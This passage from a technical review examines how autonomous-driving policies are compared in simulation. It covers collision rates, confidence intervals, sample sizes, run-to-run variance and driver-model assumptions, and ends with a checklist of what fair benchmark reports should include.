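Other benchmarks penalize delay differently. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that nuPlan's closed-loop score falls to zero for lack of progress only if the car covers less than 20% of the distance an expert driver covered. Above that threshold, the car earns partial credit. Under such a rule, many of the starting policy's time-outs would probably earn some credit, and CounterPlay's lead would shrink.

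Bench2Drive multiplies the score by 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and by 0.70 for a time-out, so it also penalizes the two similarly. SafeDrive had the best collision record of the eight systems compared in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* but ranked fifth on Bench2Drive. The paper attributes this to penalties for slow driving and time-outs.

Sometimes waiting is the right decision, and none of these scores rewards it. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) had seven driving systems approach a gap between two parked cars, and narrowed the gap in steps until no car could fit. At the widths too narrow for a car, SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 runs and averaged 52.2 on a Bench2Drive-style score. Four systems that stopped in at least 11 of the 12 runs averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

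Bulat and colleagues therefore measure two things separately at each width: how often a system tries to pass, and how often it passes without contact. They combine them in a figure called *decision accuracy*:

$$\mathrm{DA}=\tfrac12\big(P(\text{clean pass}\mid\text{passable})+P(\text{stop}\mid\text{blocked})\big)$$

A system that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. A hesitant system that stops at every blocked gap and goes through half of the open ones scores 0.75, slightly more than the 0.74 that the best system, a rule-based expert, scored across the tests. The best learned system scored 0.60. Systems that stopped reliably for parked cars still rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic.

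BehaviorBench has no scenes in which stopping is correct, so it cannot show whether CounterPlay learned to recognise usable gaps or only to go more often. The collision rates favour gap recognition, because aggressive imitation, which makes the car bolder everywhere, raised at-fault collisions to 4.46%.

Verification also seems to matter more for collisions than for the score. Without the repeat run, the score fell from 66.6 to 66.2, and at-fault collisions rose from 2.57% to 3.1%.

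### The cars that have to brake

CounterPlay's filter rejects a retry if it makes another vehicle crash or leave the road, but not if it makes another driver brake hard or lose several seconds. The other drivers in training are copies of the policy, and Sisask and colleagues found that self-play policies rely too heavily on such copies to give way. A retry can therefore pass the filter because the other drivers made room. Wei and colleagues did not measure how the trained policy affected other vehicles, and they list this as future work.

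*VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as drivers in simulated city traffic. It runs each scene twice, once with the model driving and once with the simulator's own driver in the same car, with everything else identical. The difference between the runs shows how many extra collisions, delays and missed arrivals the model causes for others. All nine models lowered the share of surrounding vehicles that reached their destinations.

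That benchmark also reports arrivals and collisions separately, which makes hesitation visible. GPT-5.6-Sol had no collisions, but it arrived in only 9.4% of the tasks it shared with other model-driven cars.

The same comparison would work for CounterPlay in the conditions where other drivers react. With replayed drivers, it would detect only collisions, because a recorded car isn't delayed when another car cuts in front of it.

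Wei and colleagues also note that CounterPlay can only find repairs among five styles they chose by hand, and that they tested it on one starting policy in one simulator. BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, so these tests don't measure whether a car that learns to enter junctions sooner would also run red lights.

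## How to read collision-free rates and average scores side by side

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which surveyed about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator, found that the most common measures of reinforcement-learning drivers are success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score. It also lists the limited variety of behaviour in simulated traffic among the field's persistent problems. A collision rate depends on both the policy and the traffic it met, so a change of traffic can change how policies rank as well as their collision rates.

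In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (March 2026), Yan and Liu trained nine vehicles together in a highway merge, one on the ramp and eight in the lane it had to join. They then tested the merging car among three kinds of simulated driver and in recorded traffic.

| Study | What was uncertain | How the policy hedges | Driver conditions | Episodes and training runs | Reported | Missing |
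|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouton and colleagues, merge | willingness to make room | belief as an input | IDM with random cooperation | 1,000 scenes, no repeat runs | collisions, time-outs, time to goal | spread between runs, other driver models |
| Ma and colleagues, T-junction | driver type | inferred type as an input | two rule-based types | three runs | success | unfamiliar drivers |
| Liu and colleagues, T-junction | driving style | learned trait as an input | two IDM types in three mixes | 500 cases per mix | success | unfamiliar drivers |
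| *Deception Game*, road crossing | pedestrian or Segway rider | guards against every type still plausible | four kinds of opponent | 1,000 trials each | failures, completions | rates with human-driven cars |
| Cheng and colleagues, multi-lane road | next manoeuvre | lower training targets when forecasts are spread out | IDM in three styles | not stated | success, speed, travel time, smoothness | success by driving style |
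| Li, Yu and colleagues, intersection | hidden destinations, unfamiliar situations | maximises the worst quarter of returns | IDM with priority rules, two densities | three runs, episodes not stated | success, freezing, violations, speed | separate collision rate |
| Keswani and Bhattacharyya, recorded scenes | time to the next violation | forecast as an input | cars that react to the ego vehicle | 1,000 scenes per dataset, four runs | success, safety cost | separate collision rate |
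| Distelzweig and colleagues, recorded scenes | who controls the other cars | self-play, or self-play plus a rule-based planner | eight | two sets of 1,000 scenes, three runs | score, at-fault collisions, arrivals | time-outs, other collisions |
| Wei and colleagues, same scenes | who controls the other cars | imitates successful retries in other styles | the same eight | 8,000 drives per set, three runs | score, at-fault collisions, repaired failures | effects on other vehicles |
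| Yan and Liu, merge | how other vehicles respond | trains all the vehicles together | equilibrium, IDM, constant speed, recorded | 500 simulated and 100 recorded scenes, five runs | collisions, failed merges, speed, gaps, smoothness | spread between runs |

Only four of the ten studies tested their policies against drivers from outside the training traffic: *Deception Game*, the two that use BehaviorBench, and Yan and Liu's.

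### No collisions in 100 episodes

If a policy's true collision rate is $p$, it completes $n$ independent episodes without a collision with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, a policy that completes 100 episodes without a crash could still have a true crash rate of about 3%, and one that completes 1,000 could have a rate of about 0.3%. A policy that crashes in 3% of episodes would complete 100 without a crash about one time in twenty.

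When there are some collisions, the *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible rates:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of episodes with a collision, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Two collisions in 100 episodes give a range of 0.6% to 7.0%. No collisions in 100 episodes give a range of 0% to 3.7%, which is slightly wider than the range from the rule of three because the Wilson interval is two-sided.

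Suppose policy A has no collisions in 100 episodes and policy B has two. If the policies are equally safe, the two collisions are equally likely to fall anywhere among the 200 episodes, so both fall in B's episodes about a quarter of the time and both fall in A's equally often. A gap this large therefore arises by chance about half the time ($p\approx0.5$). With no collisions for A, B would need six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

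Larger tests can also leave doubt about how much a policy reduces collisions. In Bouton and colleagues' merge, the policy with a belief collided about 6 times in 1,000 (confidence interval 0.3% to 1.3%), and the standard policy about 20 times in 1,000 (1.3% to 3.1%). The intervals just touch, and the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the data are consistent with anything from a modest to a very large reduction.

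To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between two true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each policy needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.8\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

episodes. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 episodes per policy, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,000. The safer the policies get, the more testing it takes to rank them.

### The same scenes for every policy

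Testing the policies on identical scenes makes a comparison more sensitive, because some scenes are hard for any driver. Suppose policy A collides in 30 of 1,000 scenes and policy B in 20. If each policy was tested on different scenes, the difference could easily be chance ($p\approx0.15$). If the scenes are the same, and both policies collide in 18 of them, then only A collides in 12 and only B in 2. If the policies were equally safe, a split this uneven would be rare ($p\approx0.01$).

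A reader can run this test only if the researchers publish the outcome of each scene, or at least the number of scenes in which just one policy crashed. Wei and colleagues come close, because they group drives by how the starting policy's attempt ended and report how the retrained policies did in each group. On BehaviorBench's random scenes, the starting policy completed 75.6% of drives, and CounterPlay completed about 88.6%. That net gain of 13 points includes a loss of 2.1 points, because CounterPlay failed in 2.8% of the drives that the starting policy had completed.

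Reusing the same scenes can also make a sample look larger than it is. Wei and colleagues' 8,000 drives are 1,000 scenes, each driven in eight kinds of traffic. A junction that is hard in one kind of traffic is probably hard in the others, so the drives are not independent. If the outcomes within a scene had a correlation of 0.5, the 8,000 drives would provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones.

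### Variation between training runs

More test scenes give a more precise figure for one trained network, but they give no information about what the same method would produce if someone trained it again. If training runs differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each of $K$ networks drives $n$ fresh scenes with success rate $s$, the average has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{s(1-s)}{n}\right)}$$

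Suppose that $\sigma$ is 2 points and $s$ is 90%. Testing one network on 1,000 scenes gives a standard error of 2.2 points, and testing it on 10,000 scenes lowers this only to 2.0. Testing three networks on 1,000 scenes each lowers it to 1.3 points with only 3,000 scenes in total.

Li, Yu and colleagues' intersection results show how large $\sigma$ can be. Their standard reinforcement-learning baseline, SAC, succeeded in 75.4% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points over three runs. With three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side of the mean, which here is 38 points. RUDC-T, the safer version of their own system, averaged 92.3% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A standard test of the 17-point gap gives $p\approx0.2$, mostly because SAC's results vary so much between runs. This variation also matters in practice, since a developer who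 trains SAC once could get a good policy or a bad one.

A small spread can also mislead if the runs share most of their training. Wei and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.14 points for CounterPlay's score over three runs, but all three started from the same network and repeated only the last 1% of the training. The figure therefore does not measure how much the score would vary with a different starting network.

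### When the mix of drivers decides the winner

Suppose policy A is collision-free in 99.5% of episodes with cautious drivers and 90% with aggressive ones, while policy B is collision-free in 98.5% and 95%.

| Share of aggressive episodes | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| 17% (one in six) | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 50% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

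Policy A leads policy B by 1 point with cautious drivers and trails by 5 with aggressive ones, so B ranks higher overall once more than $1/(1+5)$, or one in six, of the episodes have aggressive drivers. A researcher who tests the same two policies with 10% aggressive episodes will report that A is safer, and one who tests with 50% will report that B is.

The location of that flip is uncertain. By the sample-size formula, confirming A's lead among cautious drivers takes about 1,500 episodes per policy, and confirming B's lead among aggressive drivers takes about 430. A test with 200 episodes for each driver type would probably detect neither lead.

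Published results contain similar reversals. UAMP's average travel time was 1.5 steps shorter than the rMAPPO baseline's in cautious traffic but 2.7 steps longer in aggressive traffic. If the test episodes came only from those two traffic mixes, UAMP would have the shorter overall average as long as aggressive traffic made up less than 36% of the episodes.

An average over driver conditions also depends on how much weight each condition gets. Four of BehaviorBench's eight conditions come from a single network, so a plain average gives that network half the weight. On the random scenes, the rule-based planner PDM and the self-play policy nearly tie under a plain average, at 57.2 and 56.8. If the four related conditions together count as one, PDM leads by 60.2 to 57.7.

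No study in the table measured how often real drivers behave like each of its simulated ones, so none has evidence that its mix is the right one. Studies should therefore report a separate result for each driver condition. The least favourable condition matters most for a robust policy, because the policy's caution is meant to help there. A single average could rank B below A even though B has half as many collisions with aggressive drivers.

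### Which collisions and which runs count

The starting policy that Wei and colleagues used has a collision-free rate in interactive drives of 96.2% if only at-fault collisions count and 91.7% if all collisions count. On the random scenes, the rates are 98.1% and 96.3%. At-fault rates also favour hesitant cars, because BehaviorBench doesn't count a collision against a car that stops in the middle of a junction and gets hit.

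Li, Yu and colleagues' combined violation rate cannot be compared with either definition, and longer episodes lower any collision-free rate, whatever it counts.

Measures of speed and comfort have a different weakness, because many of them cover only completed runs. Suppose that 80 of 100 merges are easy and take 5 seconds, and the other 20 are hard and take 20 seconds. A policy that completes them all averages 8 seconds. A policy that crashes in every hard merge averages 5 seconds over the runs it completes, so crashing makes it look faster. Comparing times only on scenes that both policies completed would remove this advantage. Another option is to count each failed run as taking the full time limit. With a limit of 50 seconds, the second policy's average becomes 14 seconds.

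Cheng and colleagues' travel-time measure has this weakness because a car that crashes never reaches its goal. Their comfort measure covers only the time each car is active, so a car that crashes after a few seconds contributes only those seconds.

### Test drivers who come from the training traffic

Yan and Liu's merge shows why it is useful to compare results under different driver conditions. They looked for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no vehicle can do better by changing its own policy alone. Training many self-interested drivers at once doesn't always reach one, so they designed the rewards to produce a *potential game*. In such a game, all the vehicles share a single function called the potential. When one vehicle alone changes its policy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that vehicle's own total reward. Training can then look for an equilibrium by increasing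 the potential.

The conditions allow two kinds of reward. Some terms depend only on the vehicle itself, such as staying near 15 m/s and accelerating gently. Others concern pairs of vehicles, such as keeping a time gap at the merge point, and must be the same for both vehicles. In the resulting equilibrium, a main-road driver has as much reason as the merging car to avoid a tight merge. In one example run, the four cars ahead sped up and the four behind slowed down, which opened a gap for the merging car. Real main-road drivers have priority and often feel no obligation to help avoid a tight merge.

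For comparison, Yan and Liu trained a second policy alone among IDM cars, with the same rewards. They tested both policies on 500 merges with each of three kinds of car: cars that follow the equilibrium policy, IDM cars, and cars that never change speed. Each cell gives the result for the jointly trained policy, then for the policy trained alone. All figures are averages over five training runs.

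| Other drivers | Collisions per 500 merges | Average speed (m/s) | Average smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 / 0 | 11.0 / 12.0 | 40.7 / 30.2 |
| IDM | 0 / 0 | 5.7 / 9.7 | 13.6 / 14.8 |
| Constant speed | 15.4 / 15.6 | 1.8 / 2.1 | 25.8 / 11.5 |

In the first two rows, Yan and Liu tested each policy with its own training drivers and with the other policy's, and neither policy had a collision in 500 merges. This is some evidence that the policies transfer between equilibrium and IDM drivers, which both react to the merging car. The collision rate rose to 3.1% with constant-speed cars, which were new to both policies, so testing with only equilibrium and IDM drivers would have missed these collisions.

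The paper concludes that joint training is safer, partly because of its lower collision rates. In these simulated merges, joint training had 77 collisions against 78 in 2,500 drives.

Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable. In training scenes, each car started at least 4 seconds from colliding with the car ahead. If the test scenes followed the same rule, a car moving at constant speed could reach the car ahead in as little as 4 seconds and hit anything in between, including a car that had merged safely.

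The averages in the last row don't show the collision risk. The jointly trained policy kept a larger average gap among constant-speed cars, where it crashed, than among IDM cars, where it didn't. The average gap mostly reflects the many uneventful merges, so it can hide the few that end in collisions. The average speed of 1.8 m/s suggests that the car mostly waited for the traffic to go past. At that speed, it would cover about 55 m in the 30 seconds that Yan and Liu used for training, yet they report no failed merges. That result must depend on where the cars started and how long each test lasted.

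Yan and Liu also used 100 merges from recorded traffic on the I-80 motorway in California. The jointly trained policy had no collisions, and the policy trained alone averaged 3.6 per 100 drives, or 18 in 500 drives over five networks. That would be strong evidence if the 500 drives were independent, but they covered only 100 different scenes, and the five networks may have crashed in the same few. If they did, the comparison is closer to 4 collisions against 0 in 100 drives, which could be chance ($p\approx0.12$).

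The human drivers in those recordings also had no collisions, but the recordings include only successful merges. Their collision rate of zero is therefore not evidence of how safely people merge in general.

### A shorter following distance is not an intent

Many studies create aggressive and cautious drivers by changing parameters of the same formulas, and the effect on traffic depends on which parameters they choose. *B-GAP* (Mavrogiannis, Chandra and Manocha, 2020) adjusted seven at once until the simulated cars reached a target rating from a program that rates how aggressive a path looks. The researchers picked the target by judgement.

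| Parameter | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap to the car ahead | 1.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Minimum distance | 5.0 m | 2.5 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking | 6 m/s² | 9 m/s² |
| Politeness when changing lane | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gain needed to change lane | 0.2 m/s² | 0 |
| Braking it may force on the car behind | 3 m/s² | 9 m/s² |

The first four rows are IDM parameters, and the other three belong to the lane-change rule MOBIL. Politeness is the weight a driver gives to the effect of a lane change on others. With the value in the last row, an aggressive driver can cut in even if the car behind has to make an emergency stop. At 15 m/s behind a car of the same speed, IDM's desired distance is 27.5 m for the conservative driver and 20.5 m for the aggressive one. This is a reduction of 25%, compared with 6% in Cheng and colleagues' simulation. Two studies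 can therefore report results for "aggressive drivers" who have little in common.

Even Mavrogiannis and colleagues' more thorough version varies driving style but not intent. The aggressive drivers follow closely from the start of the episode, so a policy can recognise them long before the critical manoeuvre. It is harder to handle a driver who looks like any other until the last moment and then either yields or doesn't.

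A test of intent would run the same scene twice with the same starting positions, speeds and driving style, changing only what the other driver does next. Li, Isele and colleagues came closer to this at their simulated intersection, where a policy that assumes every conservative driver will yield is wrong one time in ten.

The parameters may also be unrealistic in the other direction. With a maximum acceleration of 6 m/s², an aggressive driver in *B-GAP* could go from standstill to 100 km/h in under 5 seconds, which few ordinary cars can do. Coping with such drivers is a hard test for a policy, but it is weak evidence of how often the policy would crash among real drivers.

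### From simulated collisions to road crashes

Comparing a simulated collision rate with real driving requires converting collisions per episode into collisions per kilometre. GigaFlow's developers cite a US average of about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers about 91 m in a 9.1-second BehaviorBench episode. At its safest setting, CounterPlay had an at-fault collision in 1.79% of interactive drives, or one in every 56. At 91 m per drive, that is one collision about every 5 km, or about 160,000 times the US average rate.

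Hard scenes explain only a small part of this gap, since the starting policy's at-fault rate was still half as high on the random scenes. Different definitions explain some more, because the simulator counts even light contact, while many minor collisions on real roads are never reported to the police.

SMART, a model that imitates recorded drivers, caused a collision in 1.6% of scenes when Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues tested it with replayed traffic. That is about one collision every 6 km, whereas the people it imitates drive hundreds of thousands of kilometres between reported crashes. Simulated collision rates therefore don't measure how often a policy or a person would crash on the road. They can still rank two policies in the same scenes if the gap between the policies is large enough and the drivers are relevant.

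By the rule of three, showing that a policy crashes less than once in 829,000 km takes about 2.5 million km of driving without a crash, or 27 million BehaviorBench episodes. Fast simulators such as GigaFlow can simulate that distance, but the result holds only for the traffic in the simulator.

### What a fair comparison reports

- The number of episodes and collisions behind every percentage, with an interval for each rate.
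- The outcome of each scene, on scenes that all the policies share, so that readers can count those in which only one policy crashed.
- The result of every training run, with enough runs to separate a better method from a lucky one.
- A separate result for each driver condition, marked to show which drivers each policy met in training, and the mix at which the ranking flips.
- All collisions, at-fault collisions, successes and time-outs, each with its definition.
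- Travel time and comfort on the scenes that every policy completed, alongside the completion rates.
- At least one test in which only the other driver's next move changes.
- The time limit and the average distance driven per episode, so that readers can work out collisions per kilometre.
- The same measures for a car that never moves and for a model of human driving, which show what the benchmark rewards and how realistic its collision rate is.
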